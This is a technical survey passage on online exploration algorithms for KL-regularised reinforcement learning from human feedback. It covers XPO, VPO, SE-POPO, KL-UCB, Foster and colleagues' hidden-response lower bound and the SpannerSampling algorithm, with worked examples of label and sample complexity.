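The extra term in XPO is easy to compute for an ordinary language model, because the model gives a probability for every token. Xie and colleagues describe XPO as a one-line change to existing code. Developers can run gradient descent on the XPO loss as on any other, but the theorem assumes that they find the global minimum.

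### VPO and SELM

Two similar methods appeared independently at almost the same time as XPO: value-incentivized preference optimisation (VPO) and self-exploring language models (SELM). Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe all three in a common form. The learner chooses the reward function r that maximises

log-likelihood of the labels under r + α · J★(r)

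and then adopts the optimal policy for r. The bonus J★(r) is the highest regularised reward that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward.

Comparisons do not determine the absolute level of reward, so the learner could inflate this bonus by raising every reward by the same amount. To prevent this, J★(r) subtracts the average reward of a fixed *calibration policy*. If the calibration policy is the base model, the bonus reduces to XPO's extra term, up to constants.

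VPO compares two responses drawn from the current policy, while XPO and SELM compare one from the current policy with one from the base model. (Foster and colleagues describe XPO as drawing both from the current policy, but Xie and colleagues' algorithm draws only one from it.) According to Xie and colleagues, SELM came with no bound on the number of labels, and VPO's bound covered only linear rewards and depended exponentially on the regularisation parameter.

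### How VPO can get stuck on two bad answers

Xie and colleagues warned that drawing both responses from the current policy can fail even when the base model has good coverage. Li and Yan constructed a simple example for VPO with one prompt and three possible answers. Answer A has a reward of 1, while B and C have a reward of 0. The base model gives each answer a third of the time, so C_cov is at most 3 and finding A ought to be easy. The calibration policy always gives answer A.

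With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include A. The only label then compares B with C (or one of them with itself), so the learner has no information about how either compares with A. The bonus measures reward relative to A, so it grows when the estimates for B and C rise, but not when the estimate for A does. The most optimistic reward function therefore gives A a reward of 0 and whichever of B and C looks better a reward of r_max, the maximum allowed. The new policy writes A with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)). The next pair will almost certainly leave out A as well, so the learner gets another comparison between B and C and still learns nothing about how they compare with A.

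Li and Yan prove that when r_max/β is at least 3, this continues for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds with probability at least 4/(9e), or about 16%. In every round after the first, the policy falls short of the optimum by at least 1/2, whatever the value of α. With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds with a shortfall of at least 0.93. The base model's shortfall is only 0.56, so training has made the model worse.

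The failure depends on the calibration policy favouring the best answer, A. If the policy always gave B instead, optimism would push the learner towards A and C, and the learner would soon find A. But to know which calibration policy to avoid, the learner would already have to know which answer was best.

### Why a fixed opponent stops being useful

The obvious fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that each comparison reduces the uncertainty that prompted it. XPO and SELM do this, using the base model as the calibration policy. Li and Yan's other example shows how this can fail when the base model is poor.

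There are again three answers: a poor one with reward 0, a good one with reward r_max − 2 and the best one with reward r_max. The base model writes each of the better two with probability 1/κ and the poor one otherwise. Suppose r_max = 10, κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1. The learner quickly discovers that both better answers beat the poor one, but it must then tell them apart by comparing each with the poor one. The good answer loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the best answer about once in 22,000. Until one of them loses, or the base model writes one of them, the optimistic estimate for both is r_max, the policy writes each half the time, and the shortfall is about 0.93. The chance that neither event happens in the first 1,000 rounds is about 68%. If the learner compared the two directly, the best answer would win 88% of the time, and a few dozen labels would probably be enough to identify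 it.

Li and Yan show that, for β up to 1 and κ up to exp(r_max/β), the shortfall stays above 0.01 for min{κ, exp(r_max)/2} rounds with probability at least some small constant.

### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan's remedy is to let the opponent improve along with the learner. In each round, the learner draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy, then calibrates the next bonus using the current policy. As both policies improve, the comparisons increasingly involve answers of similar quality.

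They measure performance by *regret*, the sum of the shortfalls over all T rounds, and prove that it grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

multiplied by κ^β and a polynomial in the number of answers, r_max and log T. (A separate term does not grow with this power of T.) An average shortfall of ε therefore takes about (1/ε)^(2+β) rounds, leaving out the other factors. For small β this is close to the usual 1/ε², while β = 1 gives 1/ε³. The factor κ^β is only about 2.5 with κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1. In this more general setting, κ limits how strongly the base model may favour an answer that people clearly like less.

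The theorem covers only the bandit case, which has one prompt and a fixed list of A answers with no features to connect them. Even without a KL penalty, the regret bound includes a term of A²√T. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on average regret per round is trivial until T passes about A⁴, which is a trillion rounds for a thousand answers. The learner still has to maximise an optimistic objective in every round. The result is good evidence about which answers to compare, but not a practical bound for free text.

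Xie and colleagues had partly anticipated this remedy. Their general version of XPO can draw the second response from a mixture of all earlier policies, and the example with a fixed base model does not apply to it. However, the guarantee for this version still contains an exponential factor.

### What preferences cost

Li and Yan's example does not contradict XPO's bound of d²/ε², because that bound is for scores. If a grader gave the best answer about 10 and the good one about 8, a few marks would separate them. For preferences, Xie and colleagues' bound on the shortfall is

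(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(coverability · log|Π| / T)

up to logarithmic factors. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V_max/β is a cap on how far any policy's log-probabilities may differ from the base model's. The shortfall falls with the square root of T, so exp(2R_max) in the shortfall becomes exp(4R_max) in the number of labels. This is about 55 when R_max = 1 and about 2 × 10^17 when R_max = 10, far more than the 11,000 rounds that Li and Yan's example can last.

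The exponential dependence on the reward range comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If the better response wins with probability p, estimating the reward gap to within ε takes about 1/(p(1−p)ε²) comparisons. That is 4/ε² for equally good responses, 150/ε² for a gap of 5 and 22,000/ε² for a gap of 10. The number of comparisons therefore grows roughly exponentially with the reward gap between the two responses the labeller sees. A learner can keep this gap small by choosing its comparisons well, although Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the model.

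In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned this into a proof. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R_max stages. In each stage, a fixed policy called the sampler generates the second response in every pair. The learner adds a bonus for policies it predicts will beat the sampler often, and the policy it learns becomes the next stage's sampler.

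The argument has two steps. If a response y is at most 1 better than the sampler's response y′, then

r(y★) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [P(y★ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

where y★ is the best response. Against a sampler that is nearly as good as the learner, a small loss in win rate therefore means a small loss in reward, with no exponential factor. If the sampler is much worse than y★, win rates cannot identify the best response, but they can still identify a better one. The best response beats the sampler almost every time, so the learner finds a policy that wins far more than half the time, and this policy must be better than the sampler by at least a constant amount. After about R_max such gains, the sampler is good enough for the inequality to apply.

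SE-POPO needs about d · R_max⁷ · log|R|/ε² comparisons, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is smaller than exp(4R_max) for every reward range. But it is smaller than exp(R_max), the factor that learning from preferences adds in Foster and colleagues' main algorithm, only when R_max exceeds about 21.

The theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in d features, whereas linear rewards make them a sigmoid of a linear function. It requires a KL penalty that shrinks faster than 1/√T, so it has little bearing on a fixed β. Chen and colleagues extend the result beyond linear win probabilities, but their bound depends on a more abstract measure of complexity.

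SE-POPO's exact bonus also needs fresh samples from the policy during each update. These samples require no labels, so the algorithm would replace reward queries with sampling queries. Chen and colleagues found the sampling too slow in practice and dropped that part of the bonus, which leaves a term much like XPO's.

Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent, the model that generates the second response, using iterative DPO, which has no bonus. The choice made almost no difference after two rounds. The trained model beat the base model 87.0% of the time when the opponent was the latest policy and 86.8% when it was the base model. After three rounds, the figures were 91.2% and 89.4%. They report a larger difference in average reward, but their table lists the higher third-round reward under the base-model opponent. The two entries are probably swapped, since their main results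 give that same reward for ordinary iterative DPO.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps SE-POPO's focus on win rates but adds a bonus for pairs whose feature differences resemble few past comparisons. In theory, the size of this bonus again grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards, because it must cover the largest possible gap. In practice, Zhang and colleagues set the bonus's size to a tuned constant divided by the typical uncertainty of recent pairs.

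### Faster rates from the KL penalty

XPO's 1/ε² sample complexity is the usual rate for estimating something from noisy data. A learner with a fixed β can do better, because small errors in the reward reduce the KL-regularised objective very little.

In the two-response example with β ≈ 0.22, the optimal policy chooses each response with probability one half. If the learner's estimate of the reward gap is off by 0.1, its policy falls short of the optimum by about 0.0056. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces the shortfall by a factor of four, to about 0.0014, because the objective is flat near its maximum. Without the penalty, the learner would always choose the response with the higher estimated reward, and if that were the wrong response, the shortfall would be the whole gap.

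After t rounds, the typical estimation error is around 1/√t. If the regret in each round is proportional to this error, the total over T rounds grows as about √T, but if it is proportional to the squared error, the total grows only as about log T. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a logarithmic bound for scored rewards between 0 and 1. Its algorithm, KL-UCB, fits the rewards by least squares, adds a larger bonus to responses whose rewards are more uncertain given the past data, and samples from the optimal policy for these inflated rewards.

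Optimism removes the need for coverage here. With high probability, the inflated rewards are never below the true ones. This lets Zhao and colleagues bound each round's shortfall by 1/β times the average squared error on responses generated by the current policy, which are exactly the responses the learner collects scores for. An earlier method achieved the same dependence on ε, but its bound also included the square of a coverage term.

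Ignoring terms for the size of the reward class, KL-UCB needs about 1/(βε) labels, compared with 1/ε² for XPO. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1,000 labels instead of 10,000, but there is no gain once ε is as large as β. How much computation sampling requires is still an open question. The bonus is generally not linear in the features, so the inflated policy can lie outside the linear softmax class, in which case even the strong oracle cannot sample from it. Zhao and colleagues assume a planning oracle that computes the policy.

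Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extended logarithmic regret to preferences and to a broad family of penalties that includes the KL divergence. Like Li and Yan, they compare answers from successive policies. Their regret under the KL penalty grows only linearly with 1/β. This limits Li and Yan's conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have regret that grows faster than √T. Because Wu and colleagues fix the reward range at 1, the conjecture could still hold, but only where the exponential factor comes from the reward range.

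Computing the bonus requires a difficult optimisation in every round, so Wu and colleagues also propose a method without one. Under the KL penalty, at least half the time this method draws one response from a version of the current policy tilted towards high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low ones. Otherwise, it draws both from the current policy. In simulations with ten possible responses, the tilted method did better than the optimistic one. A learner with no exploration bonus was competitive with both, because a KL-regularised policy is already random enough to try every response. But a good response is seldom hard to find among only ten. The guarantee for the tilted method holds only in the limit of many rounds, so it does not bound how long the learner might wait for its first rare good response.

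## The hidden-answer lower bound: search the parameters or keep sampling

XPO and related algorithms need fewer labels, but nobody knows how to minimise their objective quickly. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the oracle framework, no algorithm can in general avoid both heavy label use and slow computation. When the base model rarely produces a good response, there are problems on which every learner must either draw many samples or request an impractically large number of labels.

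### The theorem

Their Theorem 2.1 covers problems in which rewards lie between 0 and 1, features and parameter vectors have length at most 1, there are |Y| possible responses, and the coverage coefficient is at most some number C*. Suppose an algorithm comes within 1/4 of the optimal regularised reward, with probability at least 3/4, on every such problem. Then either

T_data ≥ |Y|/8

or

T_comp ≥ c · min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C*}

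where c is a fixed constant. The result holds even if the learner has the strong oracle.

The condition on T_data is needed because the learner may request a score for any response, including one it has never drawn. It could in principle score every possible response, but for text there are far too many, so the bound on T_comp is the one that matters.

Inside the minimum, exp(β²d/2) reflects the difficulty of finding a good θ by trial and error in d dimensions, and C* reflects how long it takes the base model to produce the good response by chance. The learner can use whichever method takes less work. The remaining term, exp(1/(2β)), comes from the KL penalty, which makes very rare responses not worth finding.

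### A problem with one hidden response

To prove the theorem, Foster and colleagues construct a problem with a single prompt and three kinds of response:

- The *null response* has reward 0 and features that are all zero. The base model writes it with probability 1 − p.
- The *hidden response* has reward 1, and the base model writes it with probability p. Its feature vector is θ★, a unit vector pointing in a random direction that the learner doesn't know.
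- The remaining responses are decoys with reward 0 and zero features. The base model never writes them, so no reweighted version of it does either. They are there to stop the learner from naming the hidden response by guesswork.

Each response's reward is the inner product of θ★ and the response's features, so the optimal policy is the linear softmax policy with θ = θ★, as the theory assumes. The learner knows the list of responses and the set of allowed parameters, but not the features or the base model's probabilities.

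The probability p is the larger of 1/C* and exp(−1/(2β)). With β = 0.1 and C* = 100, these are 0.01 and 0.0067, so p = 0.01. The setup is the two-response example from earlier sections, except that the parameter that raises the probability of the good response is now a direction in d dimensions instead of a single number.

The floor of exp(−1/(2β)) on p keeps the hidden response valuable. The best achievable regularised reward is at least 1 − β·log(1/p), which the floor keeps at 1/2 or more (0.54 in the example). Without the floor, p could be so small that the KL penalty would cancel nearly all the reward for writing the hidden response, and a learner could ignore that response and still meet its target.

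### The proof

Suppose a fake oracle answers every sampling query with the null response, whose features are zero, and every reward query with 0. A learner run against this oracle can choose its queries adaptively, but the answers don't depend on θ★ or on which response is the hidden one, so its final policy doesn't either.

The hidden response is equally likely to be any of the |Y| − 1 non-null responses, so such a policy gives it a probability of at most 1/(|Y| − 1) on average. If there are at least nine responses, that probability exceeds 1/4 in at most half of the fake runs. In the rest, the policy's regularised reward is at most 1/4, because the KL penalty can only lower the reward, while the optimum is at least 1/2. The learner therefore misses its target in at least half of the fake runs.

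A real run is identical to the fake one until some query reveals the hidden response. The learner must succeed with probability 3/4, but without information it can succeed with probability at most 1/2. The probability that some query reveals the hidden response must therefore be at least 1/4. The remaining step is to bound this probability for each query and sum the bounds.

Each reward query finds the hidden response with probability at most 1/(|Y| − 1), so fewer than |Y|/8 of them together find it with probability at most about 14%. The sampling queries must therefore find it with probability at least 11%.

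For a sampling query at θ, write s for the inner product of θ and θ★. The chance of drawing the hidden response is

π_θ(hidden) = p·exp(s/β) / [1 − p + p·exp(s/β)]

If s is at most β, the exponential is at most e, so the chance is at most e·p, or 2.7% in the example. If s is larger, the chance could be close to 1, but s is seldom that large in high dimensions. The squared coordinates of a d-dimensional unit vector add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d, and so does the inner product of a fixed unit vector with a random one. The parameter vectors for which s exceeds β form a spherical cap centered at θ★, which by a standard bound covers at most a fraction exp(−β²d/2) of the sphere.

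The chance per sampling query is therefore at most e·p + exp(−β²d/2). For these chances to add up to 11%, the learner needs at least on the order of min{1/p, exp(β²d/2)} queries. Since 1/p = min{C*, exp(1/(2β))}, this is the bound in the theorem.

### Guessing θ or sampling the base model

In the example, with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a learner that keeps sampling the base model draws the hidden response once in 100 tries on average, and needs 138 draws for a 75% chance of seeing it. When the response appears, its features are exactly θ★, and the learner needs only one label to confirm that its reward is 1.

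The alternative is to guess θ and sample from π_θ. The hidden response reaches about even odds when p·exp(s/β) is about 1, which means s = β·ln(100), or about 0.46. (Foster and colleagues' informal account puts the threshold at 1 − β, but in the construction it is never above 1/2, because of the floor on p.) How often a random unit vector gets that close to θ★ depends heavily on the dimension:

| Dimensions | Chance that a random guess reaches s = 0.46 | Average chance that one draw at a random guess gives the hidden response |
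|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 13 | 11% |
| 100 | 1 in 1.6 million | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | about 1 in 10^105 | 1.02% |

The last column is higher than the middle one because a guess that falls short of 0.46 can still produce the hidden response by luck. In 10 dimensions, guessing is the better strategy because the learner needs about nine draws on average, compared with 100 from the base model. In 2,000 dimensions, a random θ is almost perpendicular to θ★, so sampling from π_θ is practically the same as sampling from the base model, and the strong oracle is no more useful than the weak one.

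Choosing the order of guesses more carefully wouldn't help much. Since θ★ is equally likely to point in any direction, no first guess is better than another, and a null response rules out only a small region around the guess that produced it. The learner gets no signal that a guess was nearly right, so it cannot move gradually towards θ★.

### How many dimensions the bound requires

The theorem is weak in low dimensions. With β = 0.1, the term exp(β²d/2) is 1.05 for 10 features and 1.65 for 100, and it reaches 100 only at about 920 features. Foster and colleagues simplify the statement by assuming d ≥ 1/β³ (1,000 here), which ensures that this term is never the smallest.

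The table suggests that the problem becomes hard sooner than that, and a small change to the proof confirms it. The modified proof averages exp(s/β) over all directions of θ★ instead of splitting the cases at s = β. This average is at most exp(1/(2β²d)), so the chance per sampling query is at most 2p·exp(1/(2β²d)). Once d reaches 1/β², that chance is at most 3.3p, and the learner needs on the order of 1/p samples. With β = 0.1, 100 features are enough. With 4,000 features, the simplified theorem applies for β above 0.063 and the modified argument for β above 0.016.

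The other limit on the theorem's strength is exp(1/(2β)), which is only 148 at β = 0.1. The coverage coefficient can be far larger. It is about 21,600 in the one-in-a-million version of the example, while the theorem's lower bound is at most on the order of 148 samples. The gap matters less for smaller β, since the bound grows to 22,026 at β = 0.05 and to 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.01 (given enough features).

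### What the learner isn't allowed to know

XPO draws only two samples per round, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the base model's coverage. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because XPO's objective includes a normalizing term that a learner in the oracle framework cannot compute. The term depends on the features of responses the learner hasn't drawn yet. In the hidden-response problem it is largest at θ = θ★, so a learner that could compute it would have its answer before collecting any labels.

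The construction hides the features from the learner, although in practice a developer can compute the features of any text by running it through the model. The construction would still work if the learner could look up the features of one response at a time. Each lookup finds the hidden response with probability at most 1/(|Y| − 1), just like a reward query, so the learner would have to look up a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. To do better, it would need a way to work backwards from useful features to a text that has them. The theorem doesn't rule this out for real networks, whose internal structure a developer can inspect.

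A more serious omission is that the oracle returns a response and its features but not the response's log-probability, log π_θ(y|x). Most language models provide this number without extra computation, and Foster and colleagues say they left it out to simplify the lower bounds.

In their construction it would make a great difference. Consider the null response, which the learner sees nearly every time. Its probability under π_θ is

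π_θ(null) = (1 − p) / [1 − p + p·exp(s/β)]

In the example, the probability of a null response is 99% when s = 0 and 97.3% when s = 0.1. A learner that knows p and is given this probability can solve for s exactly. One query at θ = 0 gives p, and one query along each coordinate axis gives the corresponding coordinate of θ★, so d + 1 queries recover the whole vector from the log-probabilities, even if every response is null. With 2,000 features, β = 0.05 and p = exp(−10), this takes 2,001 queries, compared with about 22,000 draws from the base model. The advantage grows exponentially as β shrinks.

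This defeats one construction, but another might still work. In an appendix, Foster and colleagues define a version of the oracle that returns log-probabilities and leave its analysis to future work. They expect lower bounds to be harder to prove for this version, since log-probabilities may carry more information than features, and they expect efficient algorithms to need further assumptions. For example, it isn't clear that a learner can minimise the DPO loss efficiently without the features. Access to exact log-probabilities is also a strong assumption for a linear softmax policy, because computing them requires Z_θ(x).

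### Log-probabilities from the base model alone

The shortcut needs log-probabilities from many different policies. A learner that sees them only for the base model learns nothing about the direction of θ★, because each observation shows only that the null response has probability 0.99.

Related results suggest that this holds more widely. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) study a learner that tries, without outside feedback, to make a model put more than half its probability on its own most likely response. The learner can sample from the base model and see the probability of each response it draws. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, it can need C·log|Π|/ε² samples. Here |Π| is the number of candidate base models, ε is the fraction of prompts on which the learner may fail, and C is the average of 1/p, where p is the base model's probability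 of its most likely response. The number of samples again depends on coverage, measured here by C, even though the learner sees the probabilities.

Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, goes further and lets the learner see the full distribution over next tokens at every step of each response it draws. Take two models that differ only after certain rare beginnings, and let r be the probability that a fresh response passes through one of them. Rege proves that q responses change the learner's chance of telling the models apart by at most q·r, however much detail it sees along the way. If r is one in a million, a thousand responses are almost worthless. The detail describes only the path the model happened to take. (A learner that can resume generation from a beginning of its choice escapes this limit, which is the subject of "Returning to partial answers: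 exploration token by token".)

### One prompt and one good direction

Using a single prompt makes the theorem stronger in one sense, because the difficulty can't come from variety among prompts. But it also prevents the learner from using easier prompts to help with the hard one. If the base model often wrote a response with features θ★ on a second prompt, the learner would discover θ★ there and could then use the strong oracle to get the hidden response on the hard prompt 99.55% of the time. The coverage coefficient would still be 100, since it is a maximum over prompts. A learner with only the weak oracle would gain less, because it would still have to draw about 100 responses to the hard prompt to get the hidden one. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of transfer, and training sets usually mix easy and hard problems.

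The construction also has exactly one good direction, whereas real models seem to have many. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and measured how often a task score improved. Within a model family ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, improvements were rare in small models and became steadily more common as size increased. Their method, RandOpt, tries many random changes (5,000 in one experiment), keeps the best and takes a majority vote among them. With equal training compute, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods.

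If those models resembled the hidden-response problem, RandOpt's 5,000 random guesses among billions of parameters would have achieved nothing. Its gains are good evidence that the worst case isn't typical of large pretrained models. They are weaker evidence that parameter search can replace coverage, because they came on tasks such as school mathematics and partly from better formatting of answers. RandOpt also doesn't save labels, since it scores every guess on a whole set of training problems.

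The number of good directions also determines whether a search can save effort by ignoring most dimensions. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) restricts the search to a subspace spanned by 64 random directions, whatever the size of the model. In the hidden-response problem with 2,000 features, the best unit vector in such a subspace would typically have an inner product of 0.18 with θ★. Even a perfect search of the subspace would raise the chance of the hidden response from 1% to just under 6%.

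### Lower bounds on labels

Coverage also appears in lower bounds on labels, such as Xie and colleagues' bound for online DPO. That bound relies on a rare response too, but it applies to labels because online DPO requests feedback on every response it draws. In the hidden-response problem, a learner that ignored null responses and requested a score only for something new would need one label.

Offline learners have no such choice, because their labelled dataset is fixed in advance. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that, with S prompts, A possible responses per prompt and coverage coefficient C, reaching a small shortfall ε takes at least about S·A·C/(βε) labels, up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows in proportion to C.

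The number of labels an online learner needs can be independent of coverage. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses from a known list of K responses with no features to connect them. They prove that the total shortfall over T rounds must grow at least as fast as (K/β)·log T when T is large compared with K/β², and as √(KT) when T is smaller. Their version of KL-UCB matches both rates up to logarithmic factors, however badly the base model covers the best response.

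This is because their learner is given the whole list of responses and the base model's probability for each. With that list, the hidden-response problem would be trivial, because only the hidden response and the null response have probability above zero. The learner in Theorem 2.1 would need just as few labels, but it has to find the hidden response before it can get that response labelled.

The number of labels that deliberate exploration saves also depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) find that sampling from the optimal policy for the current reward estimates has a better guarantee than adding an exploration bonus when the penalty is strong, but that the order reverses as the penalty weakens. A strong penalty keeps the coverage coefficient small, so a bonus adds little.

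The number of responses K in Ji and colleagues' bounds plays the same role as |Y| in Theorem 2.1, and both are astronomically large for text. Features let a learner replace that number with a polynomial in d when counting labels, but the number of samples still scales with coverage in the worst case. This is also true of SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues designed to match their lower bound.

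## SpannerSampling: paying for coverage in samples instead of labels

SpannerSampling draws a very large number of responses from the base model but gets labels only for pairs whose features earlier pairs do not already cover. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, while the number of labels does not depend on coverage. It uses only the weak oracle, so it never has to sample directly from a reweighted policy.

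The algorithm has two phases. The first builds a *spanner*, a small set of labelled pairs whose feature differences cover the directions that matter for good policies. The second refines the reward estimate using responses from a policy that improves as the data come in.

### The first phase: labelling only what is new

For each of T_prompt prompts, the learner draws up to T_span pairs of responses from the base model. For each pair it computes the feature difference Δ = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂) and checks how much the pairs collected so far reveal about rewards in that direction. To do this it maintains a d × d matrix

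Σ = λI + the sum of ΔΔᵀ over all pairs in the spanner

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u(Δ) = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ)

u(Δ) is large when Δ points in a direction that few earlier pairs have covered. If it exceeds a threshold ν, the learner requests scores for both responses, adds the pair to the spanner and moves on to the next prompt. Otherwise it discards the pair and draws another. The test uses only the features, which the oracle returns with every response, so discarding a pair uses no labels.

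The threshold is ν = β/ε_stat, where ε_stat is about R_max√d and bounds the error in the fitted parameters. The error in a pair's predicted reward gap is at most u(Δ)·ε_stat, so a pair fails the test when the existing data already determine its gap to within β.

In the two-response example with β = 0.1, take λ = 1 and ignore constants, so that ν = 0.1. A pair of two bad responses has Δ = 0 and never passes. The first mixed pair has an uncertainty of 1, passes, and raises Σ from 1 to 2. The next has an uncertainty of 0.71, and so on until Σ reaches 100 and the uncertainty falls to 0.1. By then 99 mixed pairs have passed, for a total of 198 labels. (The repetition is useful because scores can be noisy, and averaging about a hundred noisy gaps reduces the error to about a tenth.)

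About one pair in 50 is mixed, so the learner draws about 10,000 responses to find those 99 pairs. A learner that labelled every response it drew would need about 10,000 labels for the same information. If the base model produced the good response only once in a million draws, SpannerSampling would need about 99 million samples but still only 198 labels.

### Why few pairs pass the test

The *elliptic potential argument*, a standard tool in the theory of linear bandits, shows that new directions cannot keep appearing for long, even with hundreds of features and an astronomical number of responses. It tracks the determinant of Σ, which measures how much of the feature space the data cover.

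Each new pair in the spanner multiplies the determinant by 1 + u(Δ)², which is more than 1 + ν². After k pairs, the determinant has therefore grown by a factor of at least (1 + ν²)^k. But feature vectors have length at most 1, so each Δ has length at most 2, and this limits how large the determinant can be. Together the two facts give

(1 + ν²)^k ≤ (1 + 4k/(λd))^d

The left side grows exponentially in k and the right side only like k^d, so the inequality fails once k is much larger than d/ν². Up to logarithmic factors, the spanner can therefore contain at most d/ν² pairs, or d²R_max²/β² after substituting for ν. This limit does not depend on how many pairs the learner draws, so it can draw more per prompt to find rarer responses without raising the cap on labels.

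The number of draws determines how good the spanner is. If a prompt yields no passing pair in T_span attempts, the chance that a fresh pair from the base model would pass is very probably at most about 1/T_span. Every prompt that yields a passing pair adds to the spanner, which can hold only about d/ν² pairs. So if T_prompt is much larger than d/ν², the spanner covers nearly all prompts well.

The learner, however, needs coverage of the optimal policy's responses. The optimal policy gives any response at most C_cov times as often as the base model does, so on a well-covered prompt its responses are uncertain at most about C_cov/T_span of the time. To keep this fraction small, the learner must set T_span well above C_cov, which means drawing more samples.

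The G-optimal design in Kim and colleagues' sampler also picks informative responses, but it covers every possible response and requires searching through all of them. The spanner can leave out responses that the optimal policy almost never gives, so sampling is enough to build it.

### The second phase: fit, truncate and sample

The second phase lasts T_exp rounds. In each round, the learner:

1. fits θ by least squares to the score differences of all pairs from both phases;
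2. receives a new prompt and draws an *anchor* response y′ from the base model;
3. predicts the reward gap between each response y and the anchor as ⟨θ, φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)⟩, but replaces the prediction with zero if the pair's uncertainty under the spanner exceeds ν;
4. draws a response from the base model reweighted by the exponential of this gap divided by β;
5. requests scores for this response and the anchor, and adds the pair to the data.

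Foster and colleagues call the policy in step 4 a *truncated softmax policy*. Without the zeros, it would be the ordinary linear softmax policy for θ, because subtracting the anchor's features changes every response's score by the same amount.

Truncation treats an uncertain response as no better or worse than the anchor. This is almost the opposite of XPO's optimism, which favours responses that might be very good. Truncation rarely removes a valuable response in SpannerSampling, because the first phase has already covered nearly all the responses the optimal policy would often produce.

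To carry out step 4, the learner uses *rejection sampling*. It first draws N responses from the base model and averages their weights exp(gap/β) to estimate the normalizing constant Z. It then draws more responses one at a time and accepts each with probability

exp(gap/β) / (Z · M)

where M is a fixed threshold. The chance of drawing and accepting a given response is proportional to its base probability times its weight, so the accepted response follows the truncated policy. For the acceptance probabilities to stay below 1, M must be at least the largest ratio between the truncated policy's probabilities and the base model's. On average the learner accepts about one draw in M. If it rejects N draws in a row, it gives up and returns a fresh draw from the base model, but N is large enough to make this very unlikely.

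### Why truncation limits the cost of sampling

The number of samples that rejection sampling needs depends on the largest probability ratio for the *estimated* policy, which can be far larger than C_cov when the estimate is wrong. Suppose the two-response example has a third response, with a feature of its own, that the base model writes once in a million draws. Its true reward is 0, but the learner, which has no data on it, predicts a reward of 2. The algorithm doesn't force predictions to stay below R_max. With β = 0.1, the untruncated policy would write this response 69% of the time, about 687,000 times as often as the base model does, even though C_cov is only about 100.

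Truncation gives the rare response the same weight as the anchor, which is nearly always the bad response. The good response then has the largest ratio, which is about 100 again.

The general proof relies on the spanner's accuracy. For every response the learner does not truncate, the predicted gap is within β of the true gap, so the response's weight is wrong by a factor of at most e. The normalizing constant can be too small by another factor of e, and by a further factor of 2 if truncation affects up to half of the optimal policy's probability. Truncated responses have the anchor's weight, and the anchor's ratio under the optimal policy is at most C_cov. The largest ratio is therefore at most 2e² · C_cov, or about 15 · C_cov, even if θ is far from θ★ in directions the spanner does not cover.

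This bound can fail for prompts and anchors where more than half of the optimal policy's responses are uncertain, but the first phase makes such cases rare. Foster and colleagues set M to four times the bound, 8e² · C_cov, to allow for error in the estimate of Z.

### The guarantee

When the second phase ends, the learner returns one of its T_exp policies, chosen at random. Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average shortfall of these policies is at most ε. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm uses

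T_data ≈ (R_max²/β) · d²/min{ε, β}

T_comp ≈ C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · T_data²

The coverage coefficient does not appear in the first formula and appears linearly in the second, as it does in the lower bound. Apart from sampling, the learner only solves least-squares problems, inverts a matrix and computes inner products. The running time is therefore polynomial in d, C_cov, 1/ε and 1/β, which nobody has achieved for XPO.

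The proof splits the shortfall into three parts:

shortfall ≲ (1/β) · average squared error in the predicted gaps + R_max · C_cov/T_span + R_max · share of poorly covered prompts

The first phase makes the last two parts small, and the second phase reduces the first.

As in KL-UCB, the error is squared because the KL-regularised objective is flat near its maximum. The bound holds only when the errors are no larger than β, which truncation guarantees. Applying the elliptic potential argument again shows that the squared errors sum to at most about d²R_max² over all rounds. The average shortfall from this part is then d²R_max²/(βT_exp), which falls to ε after d²R_max²/(βε) rounds.

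The minimum in T_data appears because the first phase can require d²R_max²/β² pairs regardless of ε. After that phase, the error in every covered gap is at most β, so the squared-error part of the shortfall is at most β²/β = β. The spanner alone is therefore nearly enough to reach a shortfall of β, and the second phase matters mainly for smaller targets.

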